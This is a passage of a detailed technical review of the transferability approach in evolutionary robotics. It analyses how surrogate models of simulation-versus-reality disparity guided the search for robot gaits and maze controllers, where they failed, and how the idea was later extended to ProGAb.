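The number of trials given for the humanoid is the upper limit that Cully and Mouret give for all the earlier walking experiments. Oliveira and colleagues mention "several evaluations on the real robot" in their abstract.

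In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed the number of trials in advance, so fewer might have been enough. Mouret and colleagues planned about ten for the four-legged robot, which they considered realistic for such a simple problem and for trials that aren't automated. Koos and colleagues set the hexapod's number at 25. Only the maze runs stopped as soon as a controller succeeded.

After the 25 trials, the hexapod tested one more gait, the most promising one left at the end of the search, for a total of 26. With its hind leg missing, the robot tipped over in about half of the 25 trials. The program ignored those trials, so the surrogate was based on only about a dozen measurements.

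Trials also take longer than the movement itself. On the hexapod, each three-second walk took about 15 seconds of robot time, for a total of 6.3 minutes, or about a third of the run. The rest was spent simulating 100,000 walks on 16 processor cores and working out the robot's position from its camera images. Koos and colleagues point out that faster computers would shorten this computation but not the robot time.

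The robot spends most of the run waiting. In the repertoire experiment, it walked for three seconds about every two and a half minutes. Anyone returning it to its starting point would have been busy for only a few minutes in total, but would have had to stay nearby for two and a half hours.

### Compared with evolution on the robot

The Khepera that evolved collision-free navigation without a simulator needed about 8,000 evaluations over more than 60 hours, which is over 300 times as many trials as the hexapod used. Koos and colleagues list evolutionary experiments on legged and snake-like robots that took between 2 and 25 hours. Among these, a damaged snake-like robot needed about 600 evaluations and 10 hours, and a four-legged robot with a broken leg needed about 670 evaluations and 2 hours.

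Some robots needed tens of trials and others needed hundreds or thousands, but the exact ratios mean little because the experiments differed. The Khepera had to learn to avoid walls, while the four-legged robot only had to find good values for two parameters of a fixed rhythm. Some of the other robots started with a gait that already worked. The researchers also had different aims. Someone looking for the fastest possible gait has reason to continue long after finding one that would let a damaged robot resume its work.

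Evolution on the robot also needs no simulator. Building a good one takes work that counts of trials don't include. Cully and Mouret, for example, gave each part of their simulated hexapod the same mass as the real part and reproduced the behavior of its motors.

Learning time also depends on the robot. One two-legged robot in the list learned to walk in 20 minutes, about as long as a T-Resilience run, using a policy gradient method instead of evolution. It had only two motorized joints and started from a standing position.

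Comparisons on the same robot are more informative, and they show much smaller savings. On the four-legged robot, direct evolution took 20 trials and the transferability approach took 11. The transferability approach also found the gaits that covered the most distance on average. On the hexapod, local search used 50 trials and 8.5 minutes of robot time, while T-Resilience used 25 trials and 6.3 minutes. The main benefit of T-Resilience there was a better gait in most conditions.

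The self-modeling method needed even less robot time, 3.6 minutes, because moving a single leg is quicker than testing a whole gait. But its runs lasted about 250 minutes and produced the worst gaits, so robot time alone is a poor measure of a method.

### What the counts leave out

The user sets the original algorithm's diversity threshold by hand, so the number of trials depends partly on that choice. If the threshold is too high, the surrogate gets too little data. The user can lower it and start again, but the new run will need more trials, even if the old measurements remain useful.

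The user must also set a limit on the final controller's predicted disparity. The hexapod's limit of 0.1 meters is easy to interpret because it is a difference in distance walked. A limit on the summed squared errors of a whole path is harder to choose before anyone has seen typical values for the robot.

The maze and four-legged experiments also relied on motion capture. A laboratory without it would have to buy a system or choose a simpler disparity measure, as Koos and colleagues did for the hexapod.

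Choosing the behavioral features takes expertise rather than robot time. People who knew the robots and simulators well chose the features for the e-puck and the four-legged robot. If a newcomer chooses badly, the trials may not improve the surrogate much, and the newcomer may have to repeat them.

The researchers also ran many trials that a user of the method would not have to repeat. Mapping the four-legged robot's gaits took 5,500 trials, the same number as 500 runs of the method would take. The hexapod study tested about 4,000 controllers, but T-Resilience's 30 runs used only 750 of those trials, and most of the rest tested rival methods.

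For the repertoire, however, a user may well want extra tests. Cully and Mouret ran 30 more trials on each collection to measure its accuracy, which left about 345 of the 375 controllers untested. At 15 seconds per trial, testing the whole collection would take more than an hour and a half. A user who needs to know exactly where each gait leads would need far more than 60 trials.

### Which controllers had already worked on the robot?

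The researchers chose the final controller from those they had tested on the physical robot, taking the first that succeeded in the maze and the one that went farthest on the hexapod. The trials therefore helped train the surrogate and gave the researchers several chances to find a good controller.

Those extra chances can make a method look good even if its surrogate is poor. Suppose each gait tested on the hexapod has a one in ten chance of walking well. If the 26 trials are independent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one finds a good gait, even if the surrogate's predictions are useless. This can't fully explain T-Resilience's lead over local search, which had more trials and also kept the best gait it had measured, but it makes the surrogate's contribution harder to judge.

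The experiment on the four-legged robot is a cleaner test because the researchers chose the final controller by its simulated fitness and the surrogate's prediction, then ran it on the robot only to measure the result. If it failed, they could not replace it with an earlier controller that had worked. The close match between simulated and real distances is therefore direct evidence that the surrogate helped to pick reliable gaits.

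The algorithm also used the surrogate's predictions to decide which controllers to keep in the repertoire. The 30 extra trials came after that decision, so they could not improve the repertoire.

The hexapod's procedure is more sensible for practical use. One more trial adds little work to a whole run, and it can keep a user from relying on a controller that doesn't work.

### Would testing several simulation champions have been enough?

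The simulation-only baseline used one robot trial per run, while the transferability approach used about six per maze run. A fairer baseline would run the simulation-only method six times, test the best controller from each run on the robot, and keep one that works. The papers did not include this baseline, so the figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

Three of the ten simulation champions solved the real maze. If each new champion has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that six in a row fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Testing six champions would therefore find a working controller about 88 percent of the time, and testing eleven would find one about 98 percent of the time. Someone who stops at the first success would need 3.3 trials on average.

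The weak point is the 30 percent, because it comes from only ten runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 7 to 65 percent, which leads to very different conclusions:

| Chance that one champion works | At least one success in 6 trials | At least one success in 11 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 34% | 53% |
| 30% | 88% | 98% |
| 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The transferability approach would be far better than testing six champions at the low end of the range, but hardly any different at the high end. If the 30 percent figure is right, the six-champion method would match the transferability approach's ten successes in ten runs about 29 percent of the time. The maze experiment therefore can't show that the surrogate did better than a few extra attempts would have.

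Extra champions take more computing time. If a simulation-only search takes about as long as a run of the full method, around 0.75 hours, six of them take more than four hours on one computer. They can run on six computers at once, and the robot isn't needed until they finish. The user can then do all the trials in one session, without a surrogate, behavioral features or motion capture. The champions must come from separate searches, though, because the best controllers from one population are often closely related and depend on the same simulator error.

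The same idea could have worked on the four-legged robot. Its simulation champions walked 411 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some were probably much better than others. Suppose that one champion in three covers 1,000 mm on the robot and the others only 100 mm. The average would be 400 mm and the standard deviation 424 mm, close to the measured values. Someone who tested eleven such champions would have a 99 percent chance of finding one that covers 1,000 mm, farther than the transferability approach's average of 848 mm. Other distributions with the same average and spread would give different results, but the example shows that comparing the method with a single champion could greatly overstate its advantage.

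Testing simulation champions on the robot works less well when few of them succeed. If only one champion in a hundred works, eleven trials will find a working one about 10 percent of the time, and the failures don't improve the next search. In the transferability approach, each failure can lower the scores of similar controllers while the search is still running. A fair test of that advantage would give both methods the same number of hardware trials on a task where simulation champions almost always fail.

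## When was the surrogate model itself misled?

A failed hardware trial improves the rest of the search only if the surrogate model generalizes correctly from it to untested controllers. Checking this on a robot would take many hardware trials. In their 2013 journal article, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore studied the surrogate's accuracy without a robot. They used a crude simulator as the simulation and a better one in place of reality, so they could compare predicted and true disparity for many more controllers.

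### How accurate were the predictions?

The best scores were about 14,000 mm in the crude simulator but only 1,300 to 1,400 mm in the better one. The usual simulator of the four-legged robot is much closer to reality, since Mouret and colleagues put the best possible distance at about 1,500 mm both in that simulator and with the real robot.

With 25 trials, predicted and true disparity had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The predictions therefore accounted for about 58 percent (0.76 squared) of the variation in true disparity. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the surrogate would correctly rank two random controllers by transferability about 77 percent of the time.

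That accuracy is good enough to steer a population away from bad regions, but less useful for choosing among the last few candidates, which tend to be similar. If their true disparities varied only half as much and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.5, and the surrogate would order only two thirds of the pairs correctly. Trials made late in a run can offset some of this loss, because they come from the regions where the population has gathered.

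Adding 20 trials, for a total of 45, did not improve the correlation, which was 0.74. The remaining errors probably came from the behavioral features or the interpolation method, neither of which improves with more data. But the runs on the physical four-legged robot used only 11 trials, so the surrogate may have been less accurate there.

These numbers could also overstate how accurate the surrogate would be on a real robot. The crude simulator lets a robot go ten times too far, and such gross errors may be easier to predict than a slight excess of grip. The better simulator also has no worn motors or measurement noise.

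### Why extreme behaviors get average scores

Inverse distance weighting predicts a weighted average of the disparities measured so far, so no prediction can lie outside their range. As expected, Koos and his coauthors found that the surrogate underestimated the disparity of the worst controllers and overestimated that of the best.

The correlation between predicted and true disparities does not reveal whether the surrogate's predictions span too narrow a range. If three gaits have true disparities of 10, 50 and 90 and the surrogate predicts 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is perfect. A user who accepts only gaits with a predicted disparity below 20 would wrongly reject the first gait, and one who sets the limit at 70 would wrongly accept the third.

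The more serious problem is a new way of exploiting the simulator that resembles nothing tested so far. In the following invented example, the surrogate uses a single feature, the average height of the robot's body. The robot has tested four gaits:

| Tested gait | Body height (mm) | Measured disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 90 |

The fourth gait bounces, and the simulator reproduces bouncing badly. Evolution now finds gaits that leap higher and higher in simulation. The surrogate predicts the following disparities for them:

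| Untested gait | Body height (mm) | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher bounce | 170 | 84 |
| Clear leap | 200 | 61 |
| Absurd leap | 400 | 39 |

The predicted disparity falls as the leap becomes less plausible. At 170 mm, the bouncing gait is by far the nearest tested gait and dominates the average. At 400 mm, all four tested gaits are 240 to 300 mm away, so their weights are similar and the prediction is close to their plain average of 32.5. If higher leaps also carry the simulated robot farther, selecting for high fitness and selecting for low predicted disparity both favor the implausible leap.

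Changing the formula's exponent helps little. Esri's *How inverse distance weighted interpolation works*, a guide to mapping software, explains that an exponent of zero gives the plain mean of the data, while a very high one lets only the nearest points influence the prediction. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 increases the absurd leap's predicted disparity only from 39 to 45. Even a very high exponent could not raise it above 90, the highest value measured so far.

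This weakens the argument that a simple limit on body height is enough to catch bouncing robots. A model that learned such a limit would reject the 400 mm leap after the 160 mm bounce failed. Interpolation doesn't learn thresholds, so it needs a trial near the leap to reject it.

The linear regression in the later hexapod experiments has no such bounds. A straight line fitted to the four tested gaits by least squares predicts a disparity of about 430 for the absurd leap. It also predicts −14 for a gait with a body height of 90 mm, although disparity can't be negative. Regression can therefore extend a trend to more extreme cases, but the trend may not hold there.

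### How long can an exploit survive?

A trial corrects the error quickly. If the experimenters run the absurd leap on the robot and measure a disparity of 900, the prediction for a similar leap at 380 mm rises from 39 to 879. The prediction for an ordinary gait at 115 mm barely changes, from 15.2 to 15.3, because the robot has already tested similar gaits.

The diversity score makes such a trial likely because the leap is unlike every tested gait, but the trial may not happen immediately. If ten controllers are eligible in each generation and the algorithm tests one at random, a particular controller has a 35 percent chance of remaining untested after ten generations. Its offspring make discovery more likely, because testing any of them would also reveal the problem.

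An exploit that appears after the last trial is more dangerous. The leap's predicted disparity of 39 would fall below a limit of 50. If the leap also had the highest simulated fitness, the selection rule for the four-legged robot would pick it as the final controller. The hexapod's procedure gives some protection because it runs the last candidate on the robot before accepting it.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis propose simulators that estimate how much confidence each of their results deserves. A simulator could, for example, run the same controller many times with slightly different settings, such as the friction of the floor, and measure how much the fitness varies. A leap that works at only one friction value would look suspicious before anyone tried it. But this test can only reveal sensitivity to the settings someone chose to vary. If the simulator always makes feet bounce too much, every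 run could produce the same impossible leap, and the estimated confidence would still be high.

They also suggest an online database where users of the same simulator record how its controllers performed on real robots. If enough people contribute and their robots are similar, this could give the surrogate data on a leap that the user's own robot has never tried.

### Design choices that made the surrogate fail

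Koos and his coauthors also tried several variants of their method that worked poorly. One measured the behavioral distance between two controllers by comparing their whole simulated paths instead of a few features. This gave the surrogate more information, but its prediction error rose from 0.72 to 1.13 as the number of trials increased.

Comparing gaits by their whole paths can give a misleading picture of which ones are alike. When two gaits use the same leg movements at slightly different speeds, their paths drift farther apart with every step, even if the simulator is equally reliable for both. A steady walk and a sliding gait of the same speed, however, can have almost the same path. The surrogate would then predict that the sliding gait transfers well because the walk did.

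This could explain large errors, but not why they grew with more data. They may have grown because disparity adds up squared differences, which gives a few terrible gaits enormous values. If ten tested gaits each have a disparity of 1 and an eleventh has 40, the plain average rises from 1 to about 4.5. When the distances between gaits don't reflect their similarity well, each extreme result can raise the predictions for many unrelated gaits.

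Another variant measured disparity itself on three coarse features instead of on the path, and this failed too. A coarse measure can record a match when the robot moved quite differently from the simulation, so the surrogate learns from wrong data, and more trials may only add more false matches.

However, the method can still work with a coarse disparity measure. T-Resilience uses an even coarser one, comparing only the forward distance, and it worked well in several of its test conditions. Its surrogate takes each gait's foot contacts over time as input, which may compensate for the simpler measure. This suggests choosing the disparity measure and the surrogate's inputs together and testing the combination.

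The method also failed without the diversity objective, perhaps because the surrogate model interpolates between tested controllers. It cannot predict a lower disparity for an untested controller than for the best tested one, so the search can reduce predicted disparity only by moving toward gaits already tested. Without a reward for being different, the population can gather around an early success, leaving wrong predictions elsewhere uncorrected.

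The opposite extreme, always testing the most novel controller, also did worse than the original rule of choosing at random among all sufficiently novel ones. The most novel controller is often novel because it makes the robot spin, fall over or hardly move, so testing it gives the surrogate accurate data about behavior nobody wants. In the leaping example, this rule would have caught the absurd leap immediately, but it might then have used the next trials on other oddities. With only about ten trials in total, that would leave few for the gaits from which the user will eventually choose.

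The short introduction describes a similar rule but measures novelty against the rest of the population instead of the controllers already tested, so a user who follows it may get worse results. Mouret and colleagues write that the choice of approximation model and update strategy "need more investigations".

### When half the trials disappeared

The clearest failure on hardware came after the hexapod lost its right hind leg. It recovered poorly, and the program discarded about half of the 25 trials because the robot had tipped over.

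The discarded trials contained the strongest evidence about which gaits to avoid. Suppose ten similar gaits each cover 70 cm in simulation. The real robot falls immediately with five of them and staggers 45 cm with the other five, a disparity of 25 cm. If the program ignores the falls, the surrogate learns that these gaits have an average disparity of 25 cm. If it counted each fall as a distance of zero, the average would be 47.5 cm. Discarding falls therefore wastes the robot's time and makes the surrogate underestimate the disparity of unstable gaits.

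Koos and colleagues describe this as a feature of their current implementation, so it is not essential to the method. One simple change would be to record a fall as a distance of zero. This would help the search avoid gaits that fall, though it would not distinguish a gait that falls on the first step from one that falls on the last.

The remaining trials were often uninformative too. Fast gaits that the search had optimized for six legs tended to be unstable without the hind leg, so the speed predicted by the self-model conflicted strongly with transferability. Koos and colleagues explain that a random trial was therefore likely to test a gait that was fast in simulation but transferred badly.

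A surrogate needs examples of success as well as failure. If a dozen tested gaits all have disparities between 50 and 60 cm, a regression can fit them fairly well by predicting about 55 cm for everything. Those tests provide little evidence about which foot contacts cause the large disparities. One gait that keeps its weight off the missing leg and transfers well would be much more informative than another failure, but the search cannot reliably find one until the surrogate improves.

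T-Resilience did much better after the loss of the middle leg, when the robot stayed stable enough for most trials to produce useful measurements. The surrogate and the number of trials were the same in both conditions, so the difference in results came largely from what the robot could measure. Choosing trials at random does not avoid falls when most behaviors in the population are likely to cause them.

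### Controllers that missed their targets

Testing a repertoire of walking gaits exposed errors that a search for a single controller could have hidden. Cully and Mouret tested 30 controllers from each of their five collections, and in every collection some controllers left the robot far from the endpoint predicted in simulation. They attribute these outliers to regions where the surrogate approximated disparity incorrectly.

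About three quarters of the tested controllers ended within 20 cm of the predicted endpoint. In a typical set of 30, seven or eight would therefore have missed it by more than 20 cm, even though each had the lowest predicted disparity in its region.

Choosing the controller with the lowest predicted disparity also tends to select one whose disparity the surrogate underestimates. Each region held about 12 controllers on average. Suppose all 12 have a true disparity of 15 cm, and the surrogate's predictions vary around that value with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The lowest prediction will average about 7 cm, but the chosen controller's true disparity will still be 15 cm. The surrogate's predictions could therefore be correct on average across the region and still be too low for nearly every controller selected this way.

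This kind of choice occurs in every generation of evolution. Trials during the search limit the resulting errors, but the repertoire search ran only one every 50 generations.

The surrogate also predicted that no available controller was likely to transfer in some regions. Most of these were at the edge of the area the robot could reach, where movements are long or need tight turns. The predictions may well have been correct, because the simple controllers were close to their limits there.

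Other such regions lay in the interior. Cully and Mouret explain that the algorithm had too little information from the trials to find transferable controllers there. This can easily happen with random trials. If 60 trials fall at random across 30 equally likely regions, each region gets two on average, but about four get none. The surrogate can still use trials from other regions, because it compares foot contacts instead of endpoints, but that helps only if similar contacts cause similar errors.

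The collection can still contain a gait in a gap of this kind, because the best of several unreliable gaits can stay. A path planner that uses only the stored endpoints could send the robot there without warning. The planner would also need the predicted disparity and some allowance for error in that prediction.

The algorithm updated the surrogate after each trial, and the number of controllers with a predicted disparity below 15 cm rose or fell. The median of 217 such controllers at the end of the runs is the surrogate's last estimate, which another trial could have changed. Cully and Mouret planned to try other ways of choosing trials and other intervals between them.

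### When the simulator caught a measurement error

Sometimes the robot's own measurement is wrong, and comparing it with the simulation prevents a mistake. The hexapod's onboard camera gave only rough estimates of how far the robot had walked. With the tripod gait and a missing middle leg, motion capture measured 15 cm and the camera 4 cm. With the left middle leg unpowered, motion capture measured 26 cm and the camera 17 cm.

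Local search optimizes the measured distance, so it can favor gaits whose distance is overestimated. In several runs, Koos and colleagues saw it find gaits that made the camera system greatly overestimate the robot's progress. Suppose a gait covers 20 cm, but the camera measures 70 cm. Local search keeps it as the new best gait and will then reject one that covers 50 cm and is measured correctly.

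T-Resilience calculates disparity from the camera's estimate. If the self-model predicts 25 cm for the same gait, the camera's 70 cm gives a disparity of 45 cm, and the search moves away from that gait and similar ones. The algorithm doesn't have to determine whether the simulator or the camera is wrong. Koos and colleagues call the self-model a "credibility check" on the measurements, though they describe their analysis of this effect as preliminary.

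This protection fails if the simulator and the camera make the same error. If both give 70 cm for a gait that really covers 20 cm, the disparity is zero. A smaller camera error can instead create a disparity when the simulation is accurate. If the camera were off by as much as it was in the case of the missing middle leg, a gait that moves exactly as simulated would get a disparity of 11 cm. That is above the 10 cm limit that Koos and colleagues set for the predicted disparity of their last candidate.

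The check also doesn't cover the final choice, which T-Resilience bases only on the distance the camera measured. If the camera overestimated a gait's distance in one of the 25 random trials, that gait could still be chosen, even if its high disparity had steered the search away from similar gaits. Requiring the chosen gait to have a low measured disparity as well would prevent this, but it would also exclude a gait that really carried the robot much farther than the simulator predicted.

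## What does the approach miss even when its predictions are right?

Even if the surrogate model predicted every controller's disparity exactly, the search would still select for a high score in simulation and close agreement between simulation and robot, while the user wants a high score on the robot. A controller that meets both criteria will do well in reality, but one that meets neither might do even better. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux acknowledge this in their 2013 journal article and discuss two cases in which the method would lose the best controller.

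### The best real gait may look poor in simulation

In one case, the simulator reproduces the best real behavior so badly that the search avoids it. In this invented example, disparity is the difference between the simulated and the real distance:

| Gait | Simulated distance (mm) | Real distance (mm) | Disparity (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding gait | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Firm gait | 950 | 930 | 20 |

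The firm gait goes farther in simulation and has a lower disparity, so it beats the sliding gait on both main objectives. The diversity objective can keep the sliding gait in the population until the robot tests it. In that test, the sliding gait travels 1,500 mm, but the result also confirms its high disparity and reduces its diversity score to zero. The firm gait then dominates it, and the robot ends up walking 930 mm. T-Resilience picks the tested gait that went farthest, so it would keep the sliding gait, but only if one of its random trials included it.

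Koos and his coauthors reply that this case is unlikely with a sensible simulator. Most gaits that work should indeed perform at least somewhat well in a simulator with the right leg lengths, masses and joint limits. But results from their own four-legged robot give reason for doubt. Mouret and colleagues report that the best gaits in simulation and on the robot each cover about 1,500 mm, and that the method found neither optimum. Its best run reached 73 percent of the real maximum and its average run 57 percent. On the maps of performance in simulation and on the robot, the areas of good gaits overlap only in a small zone, so some gaits that work well on the robot apparently do much worse in simulation.

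Mouret and colleagues also expect the best real behaviors to be highly tuned, like the best simulated ones, rather than simple and robust. Small modeling errors are particularly likely to spoil a highly tuned gait. The quadruped results support a weaker version of the reply, which is that a reasonable simulator is unlikely to mispredict every good gait.

The method may have missed the optimum because of its objective, or because the search failed to find a better gait that does transfer. Anyone with the data from the team's two maps could settle this by applying the method's final selection rule to all the mapped gaits, using measured disparities. If the chosen gait covered about 1,100 mm, the best run had already achieved nearly everything the objective allows, but if it covered 1,400 mm, most of the loss came from the surrogate and the search.

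### The simulation champion may be the best gait after all

In the other case, the best gait in simulation is also the best on the robot, although the robot moves differently than predicted. This can happen when an error affects every gait in the same way. Suppose the real floor is so slippery that each gait covers half its simulated distance:

| Gait | Simulated distance (mm) | Real distance (mm) | Disparity (mm) |
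|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Medium | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Fast | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

All three gaits are on the Pareto front. A user who accepts disparities of up to 300 mm gets the slow gait, while the simulation-only baseline would have selected the fast one, which goes three times as far on the real floor.

Koos and his coauthors reply that the user can detect this case by testing the simulation champion on the robot. This is a better answer, since one extra trial compares how the two gaits perform in reality. However, a search that splits its population among three objectives may not find the true champion, so the user may need a separate search on simulated fitness alone. With the four-legged robot, even that search usually fell well short of the best simulated gait, and its winners' real performance varied widely, so one failed champion proves little. The test also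 doesn't show how gaits between the champion and the reliable ones would perform.

A different measure would show that the slippery floor is harmless. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, which Kadian and colleagues defined in 2020 for robot navigation. It is the ordinary correlation between controllers' scores in simulation and in reality. For the three gaits above, it is exactly 1 even though the simulator gets every distance wrong, because each real distance is the same fraction of the simulated one. A value near 0 indicates that the controllers exploited the simulator during learning.

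The correlation coefficient describes a group of controllers, so it can't guide the search away from a particular gait. But a user of the transferability approach could calculate it from the simulated and real scores already collected in the hardware trials, without using the robot again. A high value would be a reason to trust the simulated ranking and relax the limit on disparity. The estimate would be rough, though, because with eleven trials a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about −0.14 and 0.85.

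### Beating the prediction counts as an error

For T-Resilience, Koos and colleagues define disparity as the absolute difference between the distance covered in the self-model and the distance covered on the robot, so it doesn't show whether the robot did better or worse than predicted. If the self-model predicts 600 mm, a gait that covers 900 mm gets the same disparity as one that covers 300 mm. In both cases, the surrogate then raises the predicted disparity of similar gaits, including gaits that might also exceed their predictions. The original algorithm uses squared path differences, which also leave out the direction of the error.

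This is right for some tasks, such as reaching a particular spot, where the robot gains nothing by overshooting. Symmetry also protects the hexapod from gaits whose distance its camera overestimates. But if the robot only has to walk as far as possible, the method penalizes the extra 300 mm even though it is a benefit.

Counting only shortfalls would not solve the problem. The gait that covers 900 mm on the robot would then have a disparity of zero, but its fitness would still be 600 mm, because fitness comes from the simulator. A gait that covers 700 mm both in simulation and on the robot would dominate it. To reward the extra distance, the algorithm would have to add it to the fitness. That would mean predicting real performance, which Koos and his coauthors chose not to do. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* blurs this distinction when it describes their 2013 function as an estimate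 of performance in the target domain. A correct estimate of real performance would avoid both problem cases.

### Standing still agrees almost perfectly

A robot that stands still is easy to simulate. If the parameter that sets the four-legged robot's leg swing is zero, the motors hold a fixed posture and the robot stays in place, both in simulation and on the floor. The hexapod has far more motionless settings, about 244 million. Twelve of its 24 parameters set the size of the leg movements, and if all twelve are zero, the other twelve have no effect.

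A search for agreement alone could stop at any of these, so the method also needs simulated fitness as an objective. Even so, an inactive controller can remain on the Pareto front, because hardly any moving gait will have a lower disparity. NSGA-II always keeps the two ends of the best front, so the inactive controller may survive to the end of the run. The final selection removes it by also requiring good fitness.

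The same bias affects gaits that do move. Suppose the simulator overestimates distance by 10 percent of the simulated value. The disparity is then 10 mm for a gait that covers 100 mm in simulation and 100 mm for one that covers 1,000 mm. If the algorithm compares whole paths and squares the differences, the faster gait's disparity is a hundred times as large. Some of the apparent conflict between efficiency and transferability can therefore come from the way disparity is measured. But this bias can't explain why the four-legged robot's champions got worse on the floor as evolution continued, because that result is based on the real distance they covered.

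Dividing the disparity by the distance walked would treat slow and fast gaits more equally, but it would make the measure unstable for robots that barely move, because a few millimeters of measurement error would greatly change the result.

### What if no good behavior transfers?

Koos and colleagues say the main assumption of the approach is that some transferable behaviors exist. Taken literally, this is almost always true, because standing still transfers. The method needs the stronger assumption that some transferable behaviors also do the task well.

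They expect this to hold when a robot has several ways to achieve its mission. But if one joint jams on a two-joint arm that moves in a plane, the tip can move only along an arc, so most targets are out of reach whatever behaviors the search avoids. The hexapod that lost its hind leg came close to this limit. Koos and colleagues write that its stability differed too much from the self-model's for the search to find efficient gaits easily in the time available. They add that in extreme cases T-Resilience might find no satisfactory controller.

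If the disparities were exact, the user could recognize such a case because every reliable gait on the front would be slow. In practice, a poor surrogate or a short search can also make only slow gaits look reliable, so the user can't easily tell whether to run more trials or improve the simulator. Even when a good behavior does transfer, simulation and reality agree only under the conditions of the trials. The maze controllers, for example, did poorly in other mazes.

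### The cost of never correcting the simulator

The surrogate learns where the simulator is wrong but doesn't correct it. On the slippery floor, a lower friction setting might have made all three simulated gaits accurate, and the search would then have chosen the fast one. The transferability approach instead steers the search away from fast gaits, and may have to relearn this for the next task. Koos and colleagues acknowledge that T-Resilience works better with a better self-model.

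Their main argument for leaving the model unchanged is that it saves robot time. In earlier work they cite, building a self-model took about 240 tests on a hexapod and about 400 on a robot arm. For a humanoid, preliminary results suggested that identifying eight parameters would take thousands. T-Resilience used 25 trials. If every new task needed another 25, a model that took 240 tests to build would save robot time from about the tenth task onward, though some reality gap would remain.

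Koos and colleagues also question whether a robot should revise its whole self-model for a temporary problem. They point out that people with an immobilized leg still know how to activate its muscles. This argument is good when a motor will soon have power again, but weaker when the robot has permanently lost a leg.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis defend the approach on more general grounds. In a section on "the myth of the perfect simulator", they write that they don't expect any simulator to be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. That may well be true, but improving a simulator can be worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. Their own proposal, a simulator that estimates its confidence in each result, would also be used to avoid inaccurately simulated behaviors, and they expect confidence to be low for highly dynamic ones. Such a simulator would discourage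 the movements a robot needs to run or jump.

In the journal article, Koos and his coauthors also propose using the map of disparities from the trials to find modeling errors and improve the simulator. If the robot drags its feet in all the gaits with high disparity, for example, an engineer would check the friction model first. However, the search is designed to move away from regions of high disparity, so the map may have the least detail there, where the engineer most needs it.

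For a robot with severe, permanent damage, Koos and colleagues suggest first identifying a new self-model with the algorithm of Bongard and his coauthors, then running T-Resilience on it to deal with the remaining reality gap. They also suggest fitting a new self-model to the sensor data from T-Resilience's own trials to minimize the disparities. This would need no extra robot time. The old trials would remain useful, because the computer could re-simulate the same controllers in the new model and recalculate their disparities. Koos and colleagues leave both ideas for future work.

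### Adapting behaviors that the simulator gets wrong

Doncieux, one of the approach's inventors, later coauthored a criticism of it, *From exploration to control* (Kim, Coninx and Doncieux, 2019). The paper argues that the approach makes poor use of its samples, because "poorly transferable controllers are not exploited at all", and that it addresses only the reality gap. Even if every movement transfers perfectly, a finite collection of movements may contain none that reaches a given target exactly.

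Their alternative starts with a large collection of simulated arm movements, each with its predicted effect. The robot tries one and measures how far the result is from the target. The algorithm then uses similar movements in the collection to estimate how small changes in the motion alter the effect, and adjusts the movement to cancel the error. For example, a ball might land 20 cm too far away. If slowing the throw slightly shortens the distance by 10 cm in simulation, the robot slows its throw by twice as much. The simulator's estimate of the effect of a small change can be useful even though it was wrong about where the ball would land.

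Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that moves a joystick, using a deliberately misconfigured simulator in place of reality. They shifted two shoulder joints by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, and tried 1,000 random movements from the collection:

| Result | Movements |
|---|---|
| Within 10 degrees of the target without adaptation | 280 |
| Within 10 degrees after at most four adaptation steps | 226 |
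| Closer to the target, but still more than 10 degrees off | 239 |
| Adaptation failed | 255 |

The criticism is partly right, because adaptation raised the share of usable movements from 28 to about 51 percent. Many movements that a strict limit on disparity would reject need only a small correction. But each correction takes more trials, and a constant shift in two joints is a much simpler error than badly modeled foot slip. If a walking robot falls over, the algorithm may also have no small error to correct. Even in the joystick test, 200 of the 255 failures occurred because the initial error was too large, so predicting disparity could still help identify which movements are worth adapting.

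## What became of the idea?

The first new use of the idea came in 2011, before the 2013 journal article. Pinville and colleagues, including all three inventors, wanted controllers that would work in many environments, so they replaced the physical robot with a second, larger set of simulations. Mouret and colleagues call this the "exact same idea" as the transferability approach.

### One maze standing in for 180

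The method is called ProGAb, short for promoting generalization ability. In the letter maze, a robot has to remember two letters before it picks a direction. Here ProGAb replaces simulation with a run in one version of the maze, and replaces tests on a real robot with runs in 180 versions that differ in size, starting position and starting angle.

In every generation, all 200 controllers run in the single maze. A surrogate model compares their sensor readings and motor commands with those of controllers tested earlier, and predicts how well each would do across the 180 mazes. Then one controller that behaves unlike the earlier ones runs in all 180. NSGA-II selects for the score in the single maze, the predicted score in the 180 and diversity. Over 10,000 generations, this takes 2 million runs in the single maze and 1.8 million in the 180 mazes. With the same number of runs, testing every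 controller in every maze would allow only about 110 generations.

Pinville and colleagues gave five methods this budget, with 20 runs each:

| How the method evaluated controllers | Successful runs | Median evaluations until success |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed maze | 0 | – |
| All 180 mazes | 1 | 2.59 million |
| Ten fixed mazes | 6 | 1.75 million |
| Ten mazes, redrawn every generation (Jakobi's method) | 12 | 1.21 million |
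| ProGAb | 14 | 0.42 million |

ProGAb's advantage over Jakobi's method was mainly speed, since their success counts, 14 and 12, were nearly the same. The difference was clearer on a harder task, in which a simulated robot had to find up to four balls and carry them one at a time to a basket. In the 30 arenas used during the search, ProGAb's best controllers collected a median of 2.63 balls and those from Jakobi's method 2.13. In 600 new situations, with a larger arena and more starting positions, the medians fell to 2.23 and 0.74.

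ProGAb's surrogate predicts the score in the 180 mazes, whereas the transferability approach would predict how far that score differs from the result in the single maze. On a physical robot, ProGAb's method would mean predicting real fitness, which Mouret and colleagues advised against. It worked in this experiment, but the surrogate could learn from 10,000 tested controllers instead of 10 or 25. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the score or the difference is easier to learn from a handful of trials.

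### Disparity measured on real wings

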